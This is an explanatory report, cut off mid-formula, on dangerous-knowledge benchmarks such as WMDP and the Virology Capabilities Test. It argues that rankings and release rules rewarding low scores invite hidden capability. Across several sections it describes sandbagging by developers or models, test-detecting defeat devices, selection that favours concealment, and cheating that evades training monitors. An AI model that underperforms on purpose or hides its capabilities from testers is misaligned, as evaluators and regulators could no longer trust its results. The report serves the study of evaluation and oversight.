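# Safety benchmarks that reward low scores, and the incentive to underperform

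## What a low score on a dangerous-knowledge test can mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers and researchers use to compare AI models. On most benchmarks, a higher score is better. Tests of dangerous knowledge ask about subjects that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, or break into a computer network, so readers usually treat a lower score as safer. A test whose scores are interpreted this way is a lower-is-safer benchmark.

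AI companies rely a good deal on such tests. In the company reports that Epoch AI reviewed in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

A score records only what a model answered on one occasion under one set of instructions. Safety depends on the model's capability, meaning what it can do when someone prompts or trains it to do its best and it is not holding back. A model can score below its capability on any benchmark. Developers usually have good reason to investigate such a shortfall because they want higher scores, but on a benchmark where lower scores count as safer, anyone who wants a good result has no reason to check whether the model could have scored higher.

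### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used public test of dangerous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, built it with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of academics, technical consultants and industry partners, at a cost of more than $200,000. Its questions cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and each has four possible answers, one of them correct. Specialists first outlined how an attack might proceed in each field, for instance from planning to release in biology, or from scouting a target to controlling a compromised machine in cybersecurity. They then wrote questions about the knowledge an attacker would need, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

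A public list of truly dangerous questions and answers would help attackers, so WMDP tests knowledge that precedes the hazardous detail, is closely related to it, or forms one component of it. The paper sorts knowledge by colour: green for general science, red for material such as a recipe for smallpox, and yellow for the expert-level knowledge in between. The questions cover yellow knowledge, on the theory that a model that lacks it will also lack red knowledge.

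Li and colleagues checked that theory using 122 biology questions they had pulled while writing the test because they were too sensitive to publish. Two open models scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team tried to remove the knowledge. This is decent support for the proxy, although it covers only biology and two fairly small models.

Sources give different question counts for WMDP because the team behind it removed some questions in a revision. The Center for AI Safety's announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark* gives 4,157, which matches the category breakdown in the paper's appendix. The paper's abstract gives 3,668, as does the *WMDP* page of Inspect Evals, a UK government library of ready-to-run tests. According to an update of 23 April 2024 on the Center for AI Safety's code page for *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the team dropped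 some cybersecurity questions because they were too long to process conveniently, and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse. The update gives no reason for removing four chemistry questions. The table below shows how many of the 489 removed questions came from each subject.

| Domain | At launch | After the April 2024 revision | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1,520 | 1,273 | 247 |
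| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 | 238 |
| Chemical security | 412 | 408 | 4 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 | 489 |

WMDP measures hazardous knowledge and serves as a target for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. The team published its own unlearning method along with the questions. A good method lowers a model's WMDP score and leaves its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, unchanged. The paper's results table therefore has a downward arrow beside WMDP and an upward arrow beside MMLU.

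Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They add that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. It may also have memorised answers from the open-access papers that many of the biology questions are based on.

The claim about low scores is the weaker of the two, because it holds only if a model's answers reveal what it knows. *The WMDP Benchmark* notes that a model may know more than its outputs show, and warns that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety after unlearning.

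### Correcting for guesses

Even a model that knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-choice questions right. To see what a score implies about knowledge, let *k* be the share of questions whose answers the model knows, and suppose that it guesses evenly among the four options on all the others. Then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

and, solving for *k*,

*k* = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75

A score of 40% gives *k* = 0.15/0.75 = 0.20. This means the model knows about 20% of the answers and guessed about another 20% correctly.

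Correcting for guessing lowers the published scores. In 2024 Li and colleagues measured GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at 81.6% on the biology questions and 51.8% on the cybersecurity questions. Those scores correspond to knowing roughly 75% and 36% of the answers. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 42.9% on cybersecurity, which corresponds to knowing about 24%.

The formula can mislead when a model has partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two wrong options, but never knows which of the remaining two is right, will score 50%, and the formula will imply that it knows a third of the answers. Chance also affects the score. On the 408 chemistry questions, a model guessing blindly will, 95% of the time, score between about 21% and 29%. Small differences near 25% therefore mean little, but ignorance alone does not produce a score far below that.

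The most important assumption here is that the model always gives an answer. In the standard WMDP procedure it does, because the software takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability. If a tester lets the model reply in its own words, the model will sometimes refuse to answer. If the tester marks refusals as wrong, each one scores zero, while a blind guess would have scored a quarter of a point on average, so the formula no longer applies.

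### Five explanations for one score

An invented model answers 120 of 300 four-choice questions correctly, a score of 40%. Correcting for guessing gives an estimate of 60 known answers. That estimate is correct in only one of the five cases below. In the other four, the model knows 220 answers and can expect to guess 20 of the remaining 80 correctly, so at its best it can expect to get 240 right.

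| Explanation | What happens on the 300 questions | Correct in the test | Correct at its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The knowledge is absent | The model knows 60 answers, guesses at 240 and gets 60 of those right | 120 | 120 |
| The tester elicits it poorly | A bare prompt brings out 60 of the 220 known answers; the model guesses at 240 and gets 60 right | 120 | 240 |
| The model refuses | It declines 150 questions and gets 120 of the other 150 right | 120 | 240 |
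| Training suppresses the knowledge | Further training blocks 160 of the 220 known answers; the model guesses at 240 and gets 60 right | 120 | 240 |
| Someone withholds it deliberately | The model could get 240 right and picks a wrong option on 120 of them | 120 | 240 |

A low score can mean that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, which is the result a safety reader hopes for. The training data may never have included the material, or the developer may have filtered it out. Even then, the score describes only the model that was tested. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to supply the missing information by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

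Elicitation means bringing out a model's full capability in a test, through prompts, tools or training. Under-elicitation is when a model scores below its capability because the tester did too little of this work or did it poorly, and it can happen without anyone intending it. The effect can be large. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the company blog noze, quotes results from ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks. In those results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the ARC-AGI-3 test and 99% with a new harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test knowledge of weapons, and a high score on it is desirable, so people had a motive to build a better harness. On a dangerous-knowledge test, where a low score is desirable, testers might have accepted the 63%.

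Refusal lowers a score without removing any knowledge. It is one kind of safeguard, meaning any measure that stops a capability from being used, including filters that block a model's output. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, found an extreme case with its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions. On the questions it answered, it did better than a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. If SecureBio had marked refusals as wrong, Opus 4 would have scored below 10% and looked like the least knowledgeable model in the comparison.

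A refusal is visible in the transcript, although it can be less complete than it looks. In a protein-design exercise, SecureBio found that the GPT-5.5 version would say it could not help, then offer a harmless alternative that included correct answers to the original task. To get around refusals, SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety fine-tuning, which evaluators call "helpful-only" or "railfree" models. On one hazardous design task in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version of OpenAI's model intended for launch refused outright, while the railfree version set a record.

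Suppression by training is harder to detect because the model still answers but gets more questions wrong. Unlearning counts as suppression when it hides knowledge without erasing it. In its announcement, the Center for AI Safety contrasts unlearning with refusal, saying that existing safeguards teach a model to suppress hazardous knowledge, whereas unlearning removes it. Removal is the aim, but a lower score can't show whether a particular method achieves it, because a model that has lost 160 answers and a model that still has them but can't produce them will both guess.

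Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on an evaluation, chosen by a developer or by the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the word to models. The definition here also covers developers, who could knowingly use a weak prompt or train a model to miss the questions on a particular test. From the outside, these would look exactly like poor elicitation and suppression by training, and only the intention would differ. A developer that applies unlearning openly, as a safeguard, is not sandbagging. A model could sandbag by picking wrong answers because its instructions or training gave it a reason to score low.

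The last column of the table matters most in practice. If the model lacks the knowledge, a user gains very little from a cleverer prompt. In the other four cases, a better prompt, a trick that gets past the refusals or a short round of fine-tuning might raise the same model's score from 40% to 80%. Readers can't tell from the reported score which case applies.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

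GPT-4 already scored above 80% on WMDP's biology questions in 2024, which left little room to distinguish stronger models. SecureBio also argued, in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, that questions about academic facts miss a major part of laboratory work, which is working out why an experiment has failed. With the Center for AI Safety, it developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a harder successor to WMDP's biology questions. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped write the VCT's 322 questions. Some include images, and the topics range from isolating viruses to growing tissue cultures. Like WMDP, the VCT leaves out overtly hazardous material.

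The same correction for guessing does not apply to the VCT, because a model must select every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones. A list of five statements, for example, has 31 possible non-empty selections, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. A VCT score of 40% is therefore a much stronger result than 40% on WMDP.

When the test appeared in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%. SecureBio measured a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 52.0% in April 2026, above every human expert who had taken the test, and reported about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol that summer. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra, the highest score SecureBio had seen.

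The Astra figure is "refusal-corrected", meaning that it is the share of correct answers among the questions the model did not refuse. This keeps refusals from being counted as ignorance, but the score will still be too high if the model refuses mainly the harder questions, and too low if it refuses mainly the ones it knows best. VCT percentages from different companies also may not be comparable. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) found that companies report on different variants of the test, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a text-only subset.

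## Indexes and release rules that reward low scores

A test such as WMDP or the VCT produces only an accuracy score. Other people write the rules that reward a low score, such as a ranking that puts low scorers first or a release policy that has fewer requirements for them. Some of these rules give credit for a refusal but not for a wrong answer, while others reward a low score equally whether the model lacks the knowledge or was given a weak prompt.

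### WMDP turned into a safety score

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety measure anything besides general capability. They define safetywashing as presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. If larger models automatically do better on a safety benchmark, a company can improve its safety record just by training a larger model.

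The team first needed a single number for each model's general capability. It took 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and several sets of mathematics and common-sense problems, and arranged the results in a matrix *B* with one row per model and one column per benchmark. After rescaling every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the team ran a principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the rows differ most. If PC₁ stands for those weights, the score of model *i* is

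capability score = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, so a model that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest. Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model of the time, scored 4.85, and the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then rewrote the safety benchmarks where necessary so that a higher number always meant a safer model. For WMDP this reverses the scale: the more questions a model answers correctly, the lower its safety score. Finally they computed Spearman's correlation, which compares the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on safety. For *n* models without ties it is

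ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 5, 4, 2, 3, 1 on safety. The squared differences add up to 38, so ρ = 1 − 228/120 = −0.9, or −90% in the paper's notation.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, and the team treats anything below 40% as low. MT-Bench, a conversation test often used to evaluate alignment, had a correlation of 78.7%, which suggests that it mostly measures capability. The correlations for the inverted WMDP were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. More capable models generally answered more questions about the hazardous subjects correctly and therefore looked less safe.

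Ren and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of this kind are not prone to safetywashing, which is correct in their sense of the word. A developer that scales up a model can expect its WMDP safety score to get worse, so the score is unlikely to improve unless the developer does something specific to improve it. The developer could use unlearning that removes the knowledge, but could also use unlearning that only hides it, or a prompt that happens to get poor answers. The study compared existing models with one another and did not test what happens when somebody wants a low score.

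The correlation would not reveal that a developer had deliberately lowered its model's score, either. If 26 models were ranked in exactly opposite orders for capability and safety, ρ would be −100%. If the most capable model then deliberately scored lowest on WMDP, it would take first place for safety and the other 25 would each drop one place. The sum of squared differences in rank would fall from 5,850 to 5,200, and ρ would move only to about −78%, which is still a strong negative correlation and close to the one for chemistry.

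If the safety score is 100% minus accuracy, blind guessing earns about 75%. Apart from luck or consistent misconceptions, a model can score well above 75% only by leaving questions unanswered or by picking wrong options on purpose. To pick wrong options reliably, it must know the right ones. A safety score near 100% on a long test that forces an answer to every question would therefore be strong evidence that the model has the knowledge.

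### Two risk indexes

The Center for AI Safety, where several of the *Safetywashing* team worked, also publishes a ranking in which lower scores are better. Its Risk Index, announced in *AI Safety Newsletter #66* in late 2025, averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100. One uses hazardous virology questions, and another measures how well a model resists attempts to break its safeguards. The rest cover overconfidence, lying under pressure, and deception and harmful actions in text-based games. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score at launch, 33.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which topped the Center's capability rankings, came ninth.

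The index is a plain average of six tests, so cutting one score from 80 to 20 improves it by 60/6 = 10 points, even if the other five scores don't change.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reprints the Risk Index results as of 15 May 2026, before the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The last column below shows each average recalculated without the virology test.

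| Model | Developer | Risk Index (lower is safer) | Virology component | Average of the other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 34.8 | 42.3 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 42.3 | 84.0 | 33.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 47.1 | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | 54.5 | 98.4 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | Alibaba Cloud | 56.3 | 99.5 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 57.7 | 99.5 | 49.3 |
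| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 60.2 | 100.0 | 52.3 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 69.3 | 100.0 | 63.1 |

The virology test strongly affects the ranking. Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 7.5 points on the full index but by less than one point on the other five tests. Grok 4.3 is third with the virology test and fifth without it. A 10-point improvement would lift Gemini 3.1 Pro from sixth place to fourth.

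Missing results can also change a model's rank. Qwen3.6 has no score for resisting attacks, so its index is the average of the other five tests. If it had scored 90.9 on that test, as DeepSeek's model did, its index would have been 62.1 and it would have ranked seventh instead of fifth.

The virology score is almost certainly the share of questions that a model does not refuse, so a wrong answer counts against a model as much as a right one. The questions are a subset of the VCT that experts labelled by hand as ones a model should refuse. The Center for AI Safety describes the component as a measure of a model's usefulness on dual-use biology questions, which might suggest that only correct answers count against it, while the Future of Life Institute describes it as the rate at which models refuse. Neither organization states the marking rule, but DeepSeek's and Mistral's models both have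 a component score of 100, and three others are above 98. No model has come near that accuracy on the VCT, where even GPT-6 Astra scored below 60%.

Deliberately giving wrong answers doesn't improve a model's score on this component, and neither does training the knowledge away, unless the model also declines to answer. A model that knows every answer but refuses every question scores zero, the best possible result. Going from no refusals to complete refusal improves the index score by 100/6, or about 16.7 points.

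That credit is reasonable if the refusals hold up when someone tries to get around them. Grok 4.3 refuses more than half of the virology questions, yet it scores 90.1 on the attack test, where lower is better. The attack test covers other behaviours, so that score doesn't prove that Grok's virology refusals would fail under attack. But the index adds the two results together and gives full credit for the refusals whether or not they would hold up.

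The overconfidence test, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on difficult academic questions, allows a different kind of underperformance. A model that got every question wrong and reported zero confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated. The test rewards honesty about ignorance, as intended, but it gives no credit for knowledge, so a model isn't penalized for pretending to know less than it does.

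Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, publishes another Risk Index, which combines a capability score with a safety score. It covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and its capability tests include WMDP questions. Combining the scores makes sense because a capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker model with none. But it also means that a model can get a better result by scoring either higher on safety or lower on capability.

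A simple rule of this type, invented here for illustration, shows the problem. Let *C* be the capability score and *S* the safety score, both out of 100, and let

risk = *C* × (1 − *S*/100)

A model with *C* = 80 and *S* = 50 has a risk of 40. If its developer strengthens the safeguards and raises *S* to 75, the risk falls to 20. If the safeguards stay the same but the tester's weak prompt brings out only half of the capability, *C* falls to 40 and the risk is again 20. Only the stronger safeguards make the model harder to misuse. Concordia's own weighting may differ, but weak testing can lower any index that rises with measured capability. Publishing both scores alongside the combined one at least lets readers see which of them changed.

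### Capability thresholds in company policies and law

A company's place in a ranking affects its reputation, while a capability threshold affects what it has to do before it can release a model. These thresholds are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need stronger protection. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the safety policies of 12 companies, nine of which set such thresholds.

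Anthropic's policy at the time, for example, had a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons called CBRN-3. A model reached this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Under its own policy, OpenAI will not deploy a model above the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it requires safeguards even during development for a model above the "Critical" threshold. A model that stays below the thresholds needs less security around its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), fewer safeguards and possibly less time before release.

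On paper, these policies give companies lighter duties for less capable models. A model that can help someone build a weapon has crossed the threshold whether or not a test detects that ability. In practice, the company relies on test results to decide whether the model has crossed it, so under-elicitation can lead to the same lighter duties as a real lack of capability. Seven of the 12 policies try to address this by committing the company to bring out a model's full capabilities during evaluation, according to METR's count.

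xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, were the two companies that set capability thresholds but made no such commitment. METR also notes that these two, unlike most of the others, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. This combination is unfortunate because a numerical cut-off, though easy to check, means little if nobody has tried to get the model's best score.

Microsoft's policy has a different weakness, which is that its definition of the lowest risk tier mixes what a model can do with what it is willing to do. The policy rates a model as low risk for these weapons if the model either does not respond to queries about developing and delivering an attack or responds only with public information. Taken literally, this would put a knowledgeable model that refuses in the same tier as an ignorant one. Elsewhere in the policy, Microsoft promises a deeper capability assessment that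 gives "a robust indication" of whether a model has the capability, which counts against the literal reading but leaves the definition unchanged.

Lawmakers and regulators have adopted thresholds but left much of the detail to developers. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act, must define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define thresholds and how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. In both cases, the developer sets the threshold and makes many of the decisions about the test.

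The US government took on more of the testing in June 2026. In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, President Trump directed agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and decides which models cross it. Under a voluntary framework, the developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Under the order, these provisions cannot be used to create a mandatory licence.

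A low result on the classified benchmark would keep a model out of that process. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to miss particular questions, and a government tester has no commercial reason to want a low score. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the testers used good prompts and tools, or whether they tested a version without safeguards. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

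### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. It had released them on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

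The public record doesn't support reading the directive as a penalty for a high score on a test of cyber capability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the company understood the reason to be a reported "jailbreak", a technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. It identifies the most likely legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government impose licence requirements on a company by private letter.

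The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards.

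On this account, a safeguard failed and a better safeguard fixed the problem. Anthropic did not have to lower the model's capability or its score on any benchmark. The account comes from the company with the most at stake, although the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* also traces the decision to Amazon's discovery.

Capability probably still played a part. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. The government did not withdraw those models. The directive also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. Both facts make more sense if officials were worried about what the underlying model could do once its safeguards failed. Another possible explanation is that the government was singling out Anthropic. Just Security notes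 speculation to that effect, since the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February.

OpenAI's experience weakens the second explanation somewhat. On 26 June the company limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar cybersecurity concerns. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the export controls on Anthropic work as an implicit threat and that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its point about incentives doesn't depend on its politics. Developers have seen the government hold back two sets of models with strong cyber abilities. Even without a published cut-off, a developer could reasonably expect fewer delays for a model that looks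 weaker.

### Grading companies on their conduct

The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies instead of models. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas and gave each company a grade from A to F. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The section on risk assessment looks at how a company tests for dangerous capabilities. Its indicators include whether the company runs such tests, how openly it describes its elicitation methods, whether it runs trials with human participants and whether independent experts review the results. OpenAI shared the top grade and led the section because of its broader set of evaluations and its use of external testers. A company can do well here even if its thorough testing finds an alarming capability, but should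 do badly if it reports a reassuring score from a careless test.

Rewarding conduct reduces the incentive to score low but does not remove it. The institute relies mainly on public documents and on a survey that five of the nine companies answered, and it acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful. A company could describe a thorough elicitation process and carry it out poorly. The index also includes the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index as one of its 37 indicators, so some of the reward for refusals carries over. Its influence on a grade is hard to determine because each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator.

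## Why a reward for low scores invites underperformance

The rankings and release rules described above reward a low score with a better rank, lighter duties or an earlier launch. A capable model that underperforms gets the same rewards, and making it underperform may cost its developer less than removing the ability.

### A score is a lower bound on capability

A strong swimmer can fail a swimming test on purpose, but someone who can't swim can't pass one. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) bases a formal model on the same asymmetry in AI evaluation. It draws on mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for parties who hold private information. In the model, capabilities can be "concealed but not counterfeited", meaning that an AI agent can mimic any less capable agent by failing tests it could have passed, but it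 can't mimic a more capable one.

Let *c* be a model's capability, measured as the percentage of questions it gets right at its best, and let *s* be its score. Then

*s* = *c* − *g*

where *g* is the gap between the two and is never negative. A score of 70% shows that the model's capability is at least 70%. A score of 30% shows only that it is at least 30%. Lucky guesses and memorised answers are exceptions, since they can push a score above what the model could do on fresh questions, but they are of no use to anyone who wants a low score.

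A developer who claims that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper bound on its capabilities, and the test provides only a lower bound. Yet Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer, for *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, that labs implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to justify safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability, and *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) leaves open how to design an upper-bound estimator.

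On an ordinary benchmark, the developer wants *c* − *g* to be large, so it gains by making the model more capable and also by closing the gap. On a lower-is-safer benchmark, the safety score is

100 − *s* = 100 − *c* + *g*

and the developer gains by making the model less capable or by widening the gap. Take a model with a capability of 80 and no gap, which earns a safety score of 20. Removing half of the capability raises the safety score to 60. So does leaving the capability alone and opening a gap of 40 points.

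### When hiding a capability pays

Removing a capability is expensive. The developer has to pay for research and computing time, and may also lose customers, because much of the biology that would help an attacker also helps a vaccine researcher. Hiding the capability avoids most of that cost but carries a risk of exposure. If *R* is the cost of removal, *p* the chance of detection and *P* the penalty on detection, hiding is cheaper whenever

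*p* × *P* < *R*

Suppose that removal costs 10, the penalty is 50 and the chance of detection is 10%. Hiding has an expected cost of 5, half the cost of removal. The two options cost the same when *p* = *R*/*P* = 10/50, so hiding costs less only if the chance of detection is below 20%. The table shows how this break-even point changes with the penalty. The figures are invented.

| Penalty | Chance of detection above which hiding stops paying |
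|---|---|
| 10 | No chance is high enough |
| 20 | 50% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 200 | 5% |

The top row probably best describes a company whose only stake is its place in a voluntary ranking. If the worst it faces is some embarrassment and a corrected entry, it may not be deterred even if it were certain to be caught.

A developer can also leave the capability in place, report the high score and accept the consequences. Let *L* be the resulting loss, including delay, extra security and lost sales. In the first example, honest reporting brings the smallest loss of the three options if *L* is 4, but the developer hides the capability if *L* is 30. Treating high scorers more harshly therefore increases the incentive to hide, unless detection of hiding or the penalties for it also increase.

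This simple model leaves out a lot. Staff may refuse to take part or may talk to the press, which raises *p*, and some companies would not deceive a regulator however much they stood to gain. A company also acts on its own estimate of its chance of getting caught, which may be wrong.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models the regulator's problem more generally. Agents report a type, which may be false. The regulator chooses an audit probability for each reported type, pays a cost for every audit and penalises the false reports it finds. For dangerous capabilities, this suggests concentrating audits on low reported scores, since a developer has little to gain by overstating the danger. The audits must also be reliable. If an audit finds a hidden capability only half the time, the regulator in the example must audit more than 40% of low scorers to raise the chance of detection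 above 20%.

Rewarding low scores can lead to hidden capabilities in three ways. A developer may deliberately hide what a model can do, training or selection may unintentionally favour versions that hide their capabilities, or a model may deliberately underperform because it predicts that a high score would have bad consequences.

### Deliberate concealment by a developer

*An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* gives a hypothetical example in which a company finds that its model is far better than people at changing political opinions. The company is under pressure to launch and knows which persuasion test the regulator uses, so it fine-tunes the model to do badly on that test. The model passes, and political parties start using it a few weeks later.

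Volkswagen did something very similar on emissions tests, which also reward low results. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began designing a diesel engine in 2006 to meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides. Those responsible realised that they could not design one that would both meet the limits and attract enough American buyers, so they used software that recognised the standard driving cycles regulators had published for the laboratory test. The software ran the car in a mode that met the limits during a test, then cut back the emission controls on the road, where the car emitted up to 40 times as much as US standards allowed.

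Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, starting with the 2009 model year. In 2014 its engineers improved the software by having it check the angle of the steering wheel. That March, West Virginia University published on-road measurements that differed sharply from the laboratory results. Volkswagen employees then gave regulators innocent technical explanations for more than 18 months. The company admitted the deception in September 2015 and pleaded guilty in 2017. By then, estimates of the total cost of the deception had reached about $21 billion (Los Angeles Times, 2017), or more than $35,000 for each of the cars sold in the United States.

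A penalty of that size did not prevent the fraud. In the model above, Volkswagen's *R* was very large, because honest compliance would have meant giving up the product or many of its buyers. With a removal cost of 40 and a penalty of 50, hiding is the better choice until the chance of detection reaches 80%. Repeating the official test could not make detection that likely, because the software was designed to pass it. The researchers succeeded because they measured the cars under different conditions.

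Dangerous knowledge in a chatbot is harder to expose than a car's emissions. A car gives off its real emissions whenever someone drives it, so a researcher can measure them with a portable instrument. Ordinary use of a chatbot reveals little about whether it could help someone make a pathogen, so a tester has to look for that ability and be good at bringing it out.

The legal term for Volkswagen's software is "defeat device", which Ferrara (2026) adapts to AI in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*. A model contains a defeat device if some feature of the input separates tests from ordinary use, the model's behaviour changes with that feature in a way nobody has declared, and the change produces a better result on the test's stated criterion. Ferrara counts sandbagging as a case. The low score meets the stated criterion for release but defeats the test's purpose of measuring capability accurately.

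A developer can also mislead a tester by submitting one model and releasing another. Ferrara describes how Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama-4 Maverick in a public chatbot ranking in April 2025. That version briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different one to the public. Meta stood to gain from a high rank. A company that wanted a low score could make the same substitution by giving the tester a weakened model.

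### Selection and training on low scores

A reward for low scores can favour hidden capability even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose a developer trains ten equally capable versions of a model, and their scores on a dangerous-knowledge test vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer releases the lowest scorer, its score will on average be about 4.6 points below the mean of the ten. This sensible-looking rule makes the released model look safer without making it any less capable.

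Training is a much stronger form of selection. If an unlearning method adjusts a model until it scores no better than guessing, removing the knowledge and suppressing it meet that target equally well. Such methods usually also aim to preserve the model's score on general knowledge, which may favour suppression. Erasing what a model knows about viruses is likely to damage its knowledge of related biology, while blocking answers to a recognisable kind of question could leave the rest intact.

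An experiment with self-copying computer programs shows how selection on a test can go wrong. Charles Ofria wanted to stop these "digital organisms" from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested them and eliminated any that replicated faster than their parents. The survivors had evolved to recognise the test and suspend replication while it ran. *AI Deception* (2023) describes this as learning to play dead. The programs had no intentions, and Ofria's procedure rewarded the opposite of what he intended.

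Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, cites the same experiment and works out when a penalty in training will favour concealment. The subject is cheating: a model gets a reward for appearing to complete a task, and a monitor withholds the reward whenever it detects a cheat. Let *d*ₒ be the chance that the monitor detects open cheating and *d*ₖ the lower chance that it detects concealed cheating. If the reward is 1, cheating costs *k* and concealment costs a further *h*, the expected payoffs are

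open cheating: 1 − *d*ₒ − *k*

concealed cheating: 1 − *d*ₖ − *h* − *k*

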